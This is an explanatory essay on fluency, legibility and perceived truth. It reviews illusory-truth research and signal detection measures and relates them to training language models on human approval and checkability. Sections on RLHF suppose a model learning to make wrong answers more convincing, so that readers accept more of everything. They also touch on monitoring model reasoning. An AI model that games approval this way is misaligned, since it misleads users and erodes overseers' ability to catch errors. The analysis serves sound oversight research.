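# Legibility, fluency and perceived truth: can training AI to be easy to check also make it falsely convincing?

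## Easy to read, easy to check and true: three different properties

People judge whether a statement is true partly by how easy it is to take in. A sentence tends to seem truer if they have seen it before, or if it is in plain words and clear type, regardless of the facts. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s. AI developers met a related problem much later. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, often solve problems that their users could not, so researchers train them to write answers that a person or a smaller model can check. The worry is that this training rewards any answer the checker accepts, and a checker may accept an answer because its reasoning is open to inspection or simply because it feels right. To tell these cases apart, we need to distinguish how easy a text is to read, how easy it is to check, and whether it is true.

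Processing fluency is how easy a piece of information feels to take in. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, trace it to repetition, to patterns a person has learned without noticing, and to features of presentation such as contrast or rhyme. Readers notice the ease far better than they notice its cause. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, points out that a text may be hard to follow because the reader is tired, the light is poor or the arguments are incoherent. Only the incoherence is a reason to disbelieve it. Ease is still some evidence of quality, because coherent material, and material that fits what one already knows, is easier to process. But it can mislead when it comes from something irrelevant. One example is the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate a statement as truer after meeting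 it before. Fluency is a dominant explanation for this effect, according to Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*.

Legibility is a more demanding notion, though researchers define it differently. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) use the word for reasoning so clear that a reader would spot any error in it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) require only that a person can follow the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Confused reasoning that follows wrong paths can still get full marks on their scale. They also grade only reasoning that ended in a correct answer. That suits their aim of finding out whether a monitor could read a model's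 thoughts, but it means that a high score doesn't show how readers would fare with a wrong answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures length, repetition and backtracking, and also tests whether a weaker model can complete a half-finished solution. Length and repetition are closely related to fluency. The completion test is closer to measuring understanding, although a weak model might also continue smoothly from a mistake.

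For anyone who has to supervise a model, the more useful sense of legibility is the stronger one, which is how well a person can follow an output and spot any errors in it. Checkability is a stricter property. Solutions are checkable for a given checker if it accepts the correct ones and rejects the incorrect ones, even those written to convince it. Nobody can therefore establish checkability by looking only at correct solutions.

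Suppose one writer states, "The number 8,051 is prime. It is odd, its digits do not add up to a multiple of three, and no small number divides it evenly." Another writes, "Is not prime, 8,051, since 83 lots of 97 if you do it out is that." The first text is fluent but false, and it is hard to check because a doubtful reader would have to try one prime after another until reaching 83, the twenty-third. The second text is hard to read, but a reader can confirm it with one multiplication. A claim that is easy to check can still be false. If the second writer had given the factors as 73 and 107, one multiplication would have exposed the error.

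### Accepting more and judging better

Suppose readers judge 200 solutions to mathematics problems. They accept 70 of the 100 correct solutions and 30 of the 100 incorrect ones. An editor then rewrites all 200, and readers now accept 85 of the correct solutions. The editor can't tell from the correct solutions alone whether the rewrite succeeded, because two quite different rewrites could have produced this increase.

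| Version | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted | Judgements that are right | d-prime | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Rewrite A | 85 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 67.5% | 1.04 | −0.52 |
| Rewrite B | 85 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 85% | 2.07 | 0 |

Rewrite A made everything more acceptable, and readers ended up slightly worse at the job than before. Rewrite B helped them check.

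The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint sounds and lights. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the model. Each solution leaves the reader with an impression of correctness, stronger or weaker. Correct solutions leave stronger impressions on average, but the two ranges overlap. The reader has a threshold, called the criterion, and accepts whatever lands above it. Two numbers then describe the results completely: the hit rate H, which is the share of correct solutions that the reader accepts, and the false acceptance rate F, the share of incorrect ones (some papers call it the false positive rate). From these come two measures:

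d-prime = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the center of the bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.85) is about 1.04. For the original solutions, d-prime is 0.52 − (−0.52), or about 1.05 when calculated from the unrounded values. For rewrite A it is 1.04 − 0, and for rewrite B it is 1.04 − (−1.04).

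D-prime measures discrimination, or how well a judge separates correct from incorrect items. A value of zero means that the judge cannot tell them apart. The criterion measures acceptance bias, a judge's general readiness to say "true" whatever the item, and a negative value means the judge leans towards "true". Stanislaw and Todorov report that, in jury research, different instructions about reasonable doubt change jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. Somebody who looked only at conviction rates in guilty cases would wrongly conclude that the instructions had changed that ability. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* applies the same two measures to readers of real and fake news.

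D-prime is independent of bias only if the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal width especially doubtful. Testing it requires graded ratings rather than simple yes-or-no judgements. The gap between 1.05 and 1.04 is therefore meaningless, while the gap between 1.04 and 2.07 would remain even if the assumptions were off by a good deal. The criterion also can't show whether a rewrite lifted every impression by the same amount or made readers lower their threshold, because both would give the same figures.

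Acceptance bias can improve accuracy when most solutions are correct. If 90 of every 100 solutions are correct instead of 50, readers of the original text judge 70% of them correctly and readers of rewrite A judge 81.5% correctly, because accepting a solution is usually the right decision. An ordinary user of a reliable system might well prefer A. But readers of A also accept half of the wrong solutions, compared with 30% for readers of the original, and the purpose of checking is to catch wrong solutions.

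### How a useful cue goes bad

If fluent statements really are true more often than clumsy ones, readers do well to lean on fluency. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the benefit, and Reber and Unkelbach apply it to exactly this case:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

If 70 out of 100 true statements are fluent, and 40 out of 100 false ones are, then 64% of the fluent statements are true (70 of 110), compared with 33% of the clumsy ones (30 of 90). A reader who believes every fluent statement and rejects every clumsy one would be right 65% of the time without knowing anything about the subject.

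Suppose a writer notices that readers believe fluent statements, and polishes everything until 95 of the 100 true statements and 95 of the 100 false ones are fluent. Only half of the 190 fluent statements are then true, so a reader who still believes whatever is fluent does no better than chance. That reader now believes 95 of the 100 false statements, up from 40. This can happen even if the writer doesn't mean to deceive anyone, as long as polishing statements makes readers believe them and takes less effort than making them accurate.

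The figures of 70 and 40 are invented, and it is unclear whether ordinary text has such a gap. In *Truth feels easy*, a set of five experiments, participants found true statements easier to read than false ones, but the advantage disappeared when they did not know which statements were true. Reber and Unkelbach assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent, and they defend trust in fluency by arguing that most statements people meet are true. That is a fair defence of believing what one hears, but it gives very little reason to trust fluency in particular, since on the same assumption a clumsy statement from the same source would be just as likely to be true.

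Something similar has already happened to another cue that employers use, the well-written application. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) asked job candidates and entrepreneurs to write pitches with and without ChatGPT, then had employers and investors guess how expert each writer was. Access to ChatGPT improved the pitches but lowered the evaluators' accuracy by 4–9%, because good and bad pitches looked more alike. The opposite happened with writers from non-English-speaking countries, where the tool helped experts considerably more than non-experts and evaluators identified the experts more easily. In Cowgill and colleagues' model, the effect on accuracy depends on how strongly the boost from the tool correlates with real expertise. Rewrites A and B differ in the same way, and polish doesn't harm a reader's judgement as long as good work gains enough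 more from it than bad work does.

Readers can also stop trusting a cue, which protects them from being misled by it but can also lose them the information it used to carry. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the job site Freelancer.com after it introduced an automatic letter writer. The correlation between a letter tailored to the job and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Experienced employers reacted most, and employers in general turned to workers' past records. The study measured what employers relied on, not how able the applicants were. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from the same site to simulate a market where written applications no longer reveal anything about ability. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

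Readers may also treat complex prose as a sign of quality. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined preprints, the papers that scientists post before peer review. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among preprints written without AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted ones. Publication is a rough stand-in for quality and the study is correlational, but the reversal suggests that any surface feature readers have learned to respect can lose its value as a signal once it becomes easy to produce.

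### Training a model on approval

Training can give language models the same incentive. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring rule assigns it a number, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. No simple rule can score an essay or a piece of advice, so developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict human approval. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores. Developers then train the first model on those scores, which cost far less than new human opinions. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kirchner and colleagues describe it as the direct way to make answers more legible, but say it has limitations.

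The only check on truth in this procedure is the judgment of the people who compare the answers. In the worked example, readers approved 100 of the 200 original solutions and 135 after rewrite A. After rewrite B they approved 100 again, because B gained 15 approvals for correct solutions and lost 15 for incorrect ones. A developer who rewarded only approval would therefore choose A and see no benefit in B. But rewarding approval gives a model much more reason to get the mathematics right if it writes like B. Turning a wrong solution into a right one then raises approval by 70 percentage points, compared with 35 if it writes like A. Whether training pushes the model towards A or B presumably depends on whether it is easier for the model to be right or to sound right, and on hard problems sounding right may be much easier.

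Comparing answers side by side removes the need for a threshold, but a rewrite can still mislead readers. Under the bell-curve assumptions, a reader shown an original correct solution and an original incorrect one picks the correct one about 77% of the time. If only the incorrect solution is given rewrite A, and the rewrite works by raising readers' impressions of a solution, the figure falls to about 64%.

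To find out whether clearer text helps readers tell right from wrong or makes them accept more of everything, an experiment has to measure how often they accept correct solutions and how often they accept incorrect ones. Rewrites A and B would score the same in a study that showed people only correct solutions, and A would score higher in one that counted all approvals together.

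## Repeated statements: familiarity raises perceived truth

Repeating a statement makes it easier to take in but not easier to check. Someone who reads twice on the same screen that lithium is the lightest metal has no more evidence for it than someone who reads it once. If the claim seems truer the second time, the reader's judgment has changed for some reason other than evidence.

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, ran the first experiment on whether repetition makes statements seem truer. They wrote 60 statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, all plausible but too obscure for most college students to know. Bernstein (2005) gives the example "the thigh bone is the longest bone in the human body". In three sessions, each two weeks apart, participants rated how certain they were that each statement was true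 or false. Some statements appeared in all three sessions and others in only one. Ratings of the repeated statements rose over the sessions, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of the others stayed the same.

Most later experiments have an exposure phase, in which people encounter some statements, and a test phase, in which they judge those statements mixed with new ones. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) used 64 true and 64 false trivia statements, chosen from 240 because people in a pretest were least sure about them. One true statement was "The area between the eyebrows is called the Glabella", and one false statement was "A galactic year takes 2500 terrestrial years". In the exposure phase, participants sorted 64 statements into topics such as geography or sport, so they had to read each one but had no reason to consider whether it was true.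 Immediately afterwards, they rated 32 statements, half of them from the exposure phase, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). They rated different sets of 32 after a day, a week and a month. The 567 participants in the analysis gave repeated statements an average rating of 4.51 and new ones 4.13.

The difference had shrunk after a month but was still there. *The face of illusory truth* found a similar decline. The odds of answering "true" were 2.52 times higher for repeated statements after ten minutes, but only 1.38 times higher after a week. If people would otherwise accept a statement half the time, repetition would raise acceptance to about 72% after ten minutes and 58% after a week.

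### How large the effect is

In 2010, Dechêne and colleagues published the first meta-analysis of the effect, pooling the results of 51 studies. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by half a standard deviation, and truer than the same statements at first exposure by 0.39 standard deviations. These figures are partly guesswork, because 23 of the studies gave no standard deviations and the researchers had to estimate them from the others. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, tried to update the analysis but gave up because too many papers left out the numbers they needed. They published a catalogue of the research instead.

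In 2026, Ye and colleagues combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report large effects, and small studies with null results seemed to be missing, which suggests publication bias. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect of repetition at g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.44. They also had to fill in missing figures, including 136 standard deviations, but more extreme guesses only moved the estimate between 0.35 and 0.44. The correction for publication bias is a greater concern, because it becomes less accurate when studies differ a lot from one another, as these do. Ye and colleagues also had some concerns about bias in 139 of the 182 studies, mainly because researchers had not registered their plans in advance, but those studies did not report significantly different effects.

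Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a g of 0.37 means that the average repeated statement is rated higher than about 64% of new ones, and that a randomly chosen repeated statement is rated higher than a randomly chosen new one about 60% of the time. With no effect, both figures would be 50%. On the seven-point scale in *The Trajectory of Truth*, repeated statements averaged 0.38 points higher than new ones, and both averages were slightly above the midpoint. A single repetition therefore makes an unsure reader lean towards "true", but it usually won't persuade someone who firmly disbelieves the statement.

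Ye and colleagues' estimates also imply that the true effect varies widely between comparisons, with a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect. If these effects follow a bell curve, about one in five is zero or negative. Some of the variation comes from experimenters who tried to defeat the effect, for instance by telling people which statements were false, and some may arise because the measure divides by each study's own spread of ratings. The effect was only 0.17 for news headlines, against 0.41 for ordinary statements, perhaps because researchers chose many of the headlines without making sure that readers would be uncertain about them. People also differ substantially in how far repetition sways them, according to *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (2026), which combines 808,231 trials from 59 studies.

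### Easier to process or better connected?

The best evidence for the fluency explanation is that researchers can reverse the effect by teaching participants to associate ease with falsehood. The effect's decline over time also fits, because a recent reading should help more than an old one, but a simple feeling of familiarity would fade too. The decline does count against the idea that repetition works because people forget where they read something and later credit it to a better source. If that were so, the effect should grow as memory of the source fades.

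Unkelbach and Rom proposed an alternative, the referential theory, in 2017. In this theory, people judge a statement by whether its parts connect to things in memory and whether those connections agree with each other. Reading that lithium is the lightest metal links "lithium", "metal" and "light", so the same sentence fits better into memory the next time. It is also easier to read, but the reader believes it because it fits. Ye and colleagues treat the two theories as compatible, and both may well be partly right.

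The fluency account and the referential theory make different predictions when a sentence reuses familiar words but changes how they relate. After reading that lithium is the lightest metal, a person should find "lithium is the heaviest metal" fairly easy to read. A simple fluency account would therefore predict some gain in belief, while the referential theory predicts none because the new sentence contradicts the link made by the first. Ye and colleagues cite Udry and Barber, who argue that repetition makes a statement seem truer only if its meaning stays the same. Paraphrases don't show which account is right, since a sentence can be easy to read because its meaning is familiar as well as because its wording is. The effect for paraphrases was 0.63, against 0.36 for exact repetition, but with only 16 effect sizes the difference was not significant.

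Under both theories, repetition can make a false claim seem truer if readers can't recognise it as false. Reading "a galactic year takes 2500 terrestrial years" twice makes the statement easier to process and connects its parts more firmly, although the true figure is in the hundreds of millions. In the meta-analysis, the effect was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, and this difference was not significant either.

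### More evidence or more willingness to say "true"?

Unlike the criterion alone, response times can help show whether repeated statements become more convincing or people become readier to say "true" before considering them. Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, used a diffusion model, which treats a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence that ends when it reaches one of two boundaries, "true" or "false". The drift rate is the average speed and direction of the build-up. A starting point closer to "true" represents a bias and mostly adds quick "true" answers, while a change in drift rate also affects slower ones. The nondecision time is the remaining time, spent on reading the sentence and pressing the key.

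In the first experiment, 75 people judged new and repeated statements ten minutes and one week after first exposure. Repetition pushed the drift towards "true", biased people towards that answer, and shortened the nondecision time. All three effects were smaller after a week.

The second experiment, with 81 people, makes the drift result harder to interpret. Participants read a new or repeated question and then judged a one-word answer to it, which let Stump and colleagues time the reading separately. Participants read repeated questions faster. When the model used only the time spent on the answer, repetition still affected the bias but no longer affected the drift. When the model also included the reading time, repetition affected both. Stump and colleagues suggest that people start gathering evidence while they are still reading the question. This is plausible, but it also means that the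 drift result depends on which part of the response the model counts as the decision. The bias is the safer finding because it appeared in both analyses.

"Evidence" in this model is anything that pushes a person towards an answer. A repeated false statement that drifts faster towards "true" has become more convincing without giving its reader any better grounds for believing it. Whether repetition also makes people worse at telling true from false is a separate matter, and Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, provide the figures to look at it. In their first experiment, 170 people rated how interesting 36 trivia statements were and later judged 72 statements as true or false. Half of the statements were ones that most people in an earlier study had got right ("known"), and half were ones that people had got right only about as often as by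 guessing ("unknown"). These are the results for participants who learned that 30% of the statements were true:

| Statements | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | d-prime | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, new | 42.2% | 32.0% | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Unknown, repeated | 52.6% | 41.8% | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Known, new | 70.9% | 15.2% | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| Known, repeated | 75.2% | 25.4% | 1.34 | −0.01 |

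Repetition raised acceptance of unknown statements by about ten percentage points, whether they were true or false. People could barely tell the true ones from the false ones, with or without repetition. This is an almost pure case of acceptance bias, like rewrite A in the example of the 200 solutions. For known statements, repetition raised acceptance of false ones by ten points and of true ones by only four, so d-prime fell.

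Schmidt and Heck ran three experiments. In each, one group was given mostly true statements and another mostly false ones. For known statements, d-prime was lower after repetition in five of the six groups, and the average fell from about 1.55 to 1.41. For unknown statements, it barely changed, from 0.29 to 0.27. The loss is small, and d-prime calculated from group averages is only approximate. Still, repetition seems to have reduced the benefit of what people already knew, which early researchers did not expect.

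### Does knowledge protect people?

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition raised belief even in claims that participants knew enough to reject. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition matters only when people don't know the answer. The study used statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", and assessed knowledge with published norms for what people know and a check given to participants at the end.

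To explain this, Fazio and colleagues compared two models with the same ingredients in a different order. K is the chance that a person retrieves the right answer from memory, F the chance of going by fluency, which always leads to "true", and G the chance of guessing "true". A person who consults knowledge first accepts a false statement with probability

(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

and a person who goes by fluency first accepts it with probability

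F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G.

Suppose K is 0.6, G is 0.5, and F is zero for new statements and 0.2 for repeated ones. In both models, people accept 20% of new false statements. Repetition raises this to 24% if knowledge comes first, but to 36% if fluency does, because people then sometimes say "true" without consulting what they know. For true statements the order makes no difference, and acceptance rises from 80% to 84% in both models. The models can therefore be distinguished only by false statements, and only if people know that they are false. Fazio and colleagues' data fitted the fluency-first model better, and they concluded that people sometimes rely on fluency even when they have the relevant knowledge.

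That conclusion now looks less secure. The original models assumed that people know as much about false statements as about true ones, but recognising a falsehood is probably harder. When Schmidt and Heck reanalysed the 2015 data without this assumption, the knowledge-first model fitted well. It estimated that people retrieved the answer for 68% of the "known" true statements but only 26% of the "known" false ones, so people may not have known that many of those falsehoods were false. Schmidt and Heck's own experiments favoured the view that repetition makes people worse at telling true from false, but without the equal-knowledge assumption, the results could also reflect only a shift in bias.

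Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, likewise found that revised versions of the two models explained seven older data sets about equally well. They then collected data that could distinguish between the models. Their first experiment gave 198 people true statements, plausible falsehoods, and falsehoods so implausible that hardly anyone should believe them. Repetition increased belief in all three, but least in the implausible falsehoods (0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for true statements). Only the knowledge-first model fitted these results.

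The second experiment gave 126 students a hint before each statement. For example, some students read that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't before they saw the claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine. Helpful hints made people much better at telling true from false but did not change the size of the repetition effect. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than the other model, but this time it too fitted poorly. Both models predict that repetition increases belief in false statements more than in true ones, and the experiment found the opposite.

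Repetition could strengthen belief in all claims equally and still appear to affect absurd ones less, because yes-or-no answers distort the underlying change in belief. Aktepe and Heck (2025) take this distortion into account in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*. If repetition strengthens every impression by a quarter of a standard deviation, acceptance of a claim that half of readers believe rises to 60%, while acceptance of one that 5% believe rises only to about 8%. The smaller effect for absurd claims therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people use knowledge before fluency, and the order remains open. It seems clear that knowledge reduces the number of false claims people accept without making them immune to repetition.

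### Warnings, labels and judging at first sight

People tend to underestimate how much repetition affects their own judgments, as Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) note from earlier work, which presumably makes it harder to correct for. General warnings do not seem to help much. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.34 when researchers warned participants before the first exposure that some statements might be false, and 0.44 when they did not, but the difference was not significant after accounting for other features of the studies. A warning just before the test made little difference (0.38 with it, 0.37 without). This evidence is weak because, for many of the effect sizes, the original papers did not make clear whether participants had received a warning. At least one experiment, by Jalbert and colleagues in 2020, found that a warning before the first reading reduced the effect.

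Information about a particular statement works much better. The effect was 0.70 when participants learned during exposure that a statement was true, but −0.18 when they learned it was false, meaning they later believed it less than a new statement. These cues give people a reason to change their minds, so the results reflect both how well people remember that reason and how much repetition sways them. The kind of cue also seems to matter. Telling people after a delay that a statement was false produced a strong reversal (−1.12), while labels, such as a note that fact-checkers dispute a claim, left an effect of about zero (0.04). However, those figures come from only seven and five effect sizes, respectively.

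Giving people longer to read does not appear to reduce the effect. It was 0.48 when statements stayed on the screen for more than five seconds and 0.39 when they stayed for less, although the difference disappeared under some assumptions about the missing data. Extra time probably lets people absorb a statement more thoroughly, but that doesn't protect them if they aren't asking whether it is true.

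Repetition raises perceived truth much less when people judge each statement's truth the first time they see it. In studies that asked for this judgement, the effect of repetition was 0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero, compared with 0.42 when people did some unrelated task and 0.47 when they simply read or listened. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in two large experiments with nearly identical procedures, reported in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*. Participants saw 60 claims about products, each labelled "Advertising", labelled "Study" or given no source. They then did some arithmetic and rated the truth of those claims along with 60 new ones. In the first experiment, 527 people just read the claims at first, and later rated the repeated ones as truer than the new ones, whatever the label.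 In the second, 519 people rated the truth of each claim when they first saw it, and later rated the repeated and new claims about equally.

Bell and colleagues think that people who judge a claim mentally tag it as "true" or "false", then rely on that tag instead of fluency when they see the claim again. In support of this, claims that had carried the advertising label got slightly lower ratings the second time people saw them, but only in the experiment where people had judged them the first time. People might instead learn how trustworthy the whole set is and discount everything in it, but this seems less likely because there was no significant difference between sets with 20% and 60% adverts.

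Even if thinking about accuracy removes the extra belief that comes from repetition, it may not make people better at separating true claims from false ones. These experiments couldn't test that, because all the brands were fictional and there was no right answer. The benefit may also be short-lived. Ye and colleagues put it at about two days. In an experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder, participants judged the statements the first time they saw them, but the illusory truth effect had still returned after a week, perhaps because they had forgotten their judgments.

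## Easier print, wording and explanations: clarity without repetition

Repeating a statement makes it easier to process but also leaves a memory of it, so experiments on repetition can't show what ease does by itself. Psychologists have also varied the print or wording of statements that people see only once. If ease alone makes a statement more believable, it should seem truer in bold blue letters than in pale yellow ones. Sometimes it does, but the results are much less consistent than those for repetition.

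### Colour contrast

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements about well-known and obscure cities, such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some were in blue or red, which stand out on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Students judged the faint statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clear ones significantly more often. According to Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025), in *Processing of veracity cues*, this happened whether or not the statements were true. Higher contrast therefore seems to have made readers more likely to accept a statement without helping them tell true from false.

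The effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations by a later estimate. If impressions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen clear statement would seem truer than a randomly chosen faint one only about 54% of the time. Other experiments on print have reported effects from 0.12 to more than 1.5 standard deviations, a range so wide that it is hard to say what size is typical, or whether any size is.

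Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, give more reason for doubt. They tried to reproduce a 2008 finding that a high-contrast statement seems truer after a run of faint ones, supposedly because the sudden ease surprises the reader. In two online studies, neither the contrast nor the surprise affected judgments of truth. People did read the high-contrast statements faster, so the null result can't be due to the colours failing to make reading easier. Aktepe and Heck then combined their data with the published studies and concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

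### Rhyme and concrete wording

Rhyme seems to have a larger effect. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) collected 30 unfamiliar rhyming sayings, such as "Woes unite foes", and wrote two non-rhyming versions of each ("Misfortunes unite foes" and "Woes unite enemies"). Sixty students each saw one version of every saying and rated how accurately it described human behavior, from 1 to 9. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38 and the non-rhyming ones 5.15 and 5.33. Yet when asked whether rhyming sayings are more accurate than others, all 60 students said no.

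This may not be an effect of ease. The students found all three versions about equally easy to understand, with averages of 7.06, 6.83 and 7.11. Rhyme may make the sound of a sentence easier to process, or people may take beauty as a sign of truth, which is the explanation McGlone and Tofighbakhsh prefer. Part of the difference could also come from clumsy rewriting of some sayings. "Great spenders are bad loaners" is awkward English, and "A person without reason is a deer being hunted" loses the joke about deer season.

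The same two psychologists reported a similar result in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000). Participants rated rhyming sayings, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", as more accurate than versions that didn't rhyme, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". The advantage shrank when the researchers cautioned participants to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its content, so readers can apparently discount rhyme to some extent when warned about it. Neither study shows whether rhyme makes people worse at recognising the truth, because nobody knows how accurate the sayings are.

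Concrete wording also seemed to make statements more believable. In *Truth From Language and Truth From Fit* (2010), Hansen and Wänke reported that people gave higher truth ratings to sentences like "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" than to ones like "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens". (Both are false, since Lessing wrote the play.) The effect size was 0.48, but the experiment had only 46 participants and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.19 to 0.78. This effect size, called dz, is the average difference divided by how much that difference varies between people, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for repetition.

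In 2019, Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment twice with about five times as many people each time. They registered their plans in advance, translated the original statements from German with advice from Hansen, and left out any statement whose answer a participant claimed to know. Participants rated the statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true):

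| Experiment | People analysed | Concrete wording | Abstract wording | dz (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 | not given here | not given here | 0.48 (0.19 to 0.78) |
| In person | 246 | 3.57 | 3.54 | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.18) |
| Online | 220 | 3.66 | 3.63 | 0.11 (−0.01 to 0.22) |

Some of the original statements were about places near the Swiss participants, and Hansen suggested that this might matter. Henderson and colleagues therefore wrote British and American replacements, which made no real difference. The in-person data fit the hypothesis of no effect about 3.5 times better than the hypothesis of an effect like the original one. The online data fit it only about twice as well, so that experiment is weaker evidence on its own. A tiny effect remains possible, but a difference of 0.03 on a six-point scale would have little practical importance. In her doctoral thesis,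 *Dispelling illusions of truth*, Henderson (2021) concluded that the effect of repetition is robust, but that there is reason to be sceptical about other truth effects that depend on subtle changes.

### Why repetition has a stronger effect

Ye and colleagues based their estimate of 0.37 for repetition on 182 studies, and nothing comparable exists for print or wording. Comparing effects across separate experiments is also risky, because one experimenter may have used pale grey text and another a barely legible yellow. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* by varying repetition and contrast together.

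Participants first rated how interesting 28 trivia statements were. They then saw 56 statements, half in high contrast and half in low contrast. Half of the 56 expressed an idea from the first set in different words, so the idea was familiar but the sentence was not. In the first experiment, some of the 264 participants rated how true each statement was, and others rated how pretty it looked. In the second, 102 people made both kinds of judgment, and learned which one to make only after the statement had disappeared from the screen. These are the changes in average ratings on a six-point scale:

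| Judgement | Repeating the idea | Raising the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, first experiment | +0.43 | +0.10 |
| Truth, second experiment | +0.82 | +0.24 |
| Beauty, first experiment | no significant effect | +1.00 |
| Beauty, second experiment | +0.16 | +1.28 |

Repetition had three to four times as much influence on perceived truth as contrast did. The difference in contrast was large enough to notice, since it changed beauty ratings by a full point or more. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people use the kind of ease that seems relevant to the question. High contrast makes the words easier to see, while repetition makes the idea easier to understand, which has more to do with truth. They suggest that contrast might matter more when readers have no better cue. That is possible, but Aktepe and Heck found no effect when they varied only the print.

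The referential theory, in which people believe statements whose parts fit together in memory, leads to the same prediction. Reading about Gulliver's second voyage links "Gulliver" with "Brobdingnag" in memory, but printing a sentence in blue ink doesn't link its parts. Vogel and colleagues think that fitting an idea into memory easily may be the same as understanding it easily, in which case the two theories differ less than they seem to. Another possible reason is that readers can see that the print is faint and blame it for the difficulty, but may not realise that an earlier reading made a sentence easier.

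Wording may make a claim more convincing when it uses phrases people have encountered many times before. Zhang and Schwarz (2020) found that people were more willing to accept new claims that contained such phrases. The effect did not depend on what participants assumed about the speaker's intentions or on how informative the statements seemed.

### Simplified science

Explanations might behave differently from trivia, because a clear explanation gives readers reasons they can examine. In *The seduction of easiness* (2012), the psychologist Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues asked whether people without scientific training rely on their own evaluation of scientific claims when they read easy explanations. They found that easier texts were more persuasive and led people to overestimate their ability to judge the claims.

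In *When science becomes too easy* (2017), Scharrer and colleagues had people read real articles, some written for the public and others for experts. People agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their judgments after reading the popular articles than after reading the expert ones. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* reported that they also had less desire to consult someone more knowledgeable. Scharrer and colleagues suggest that a simplified account can make readers think they already have a fairly complete picture.

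How easy a text is to understand can influence even readers with firm opinions. In *Information easiness affects non-experts' evaluation of scientific claims*, Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler tested 43 students who strongly believed that humans are causing climate change, and found that the ease of a text still influenced how they evaluated claims on the subject. With so few students, this is only modest evidence.

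It is less clear that the readers in these studies made a mistake. Popular articles tend to leave out uncertainties and rival findings as well as technical terms, so readers who agree more may be responding sensibly to a firmer case. If the claims are correct, science writers should want readers to agree more. A study would have to compare correct and incorrect claims in both styles to show whether simplification misleads people. The reduced interest in experts is more worrying, because readers can't tell from a simplified article what the writer left out. But some of that reduction may be justified too, if readers have learned something.

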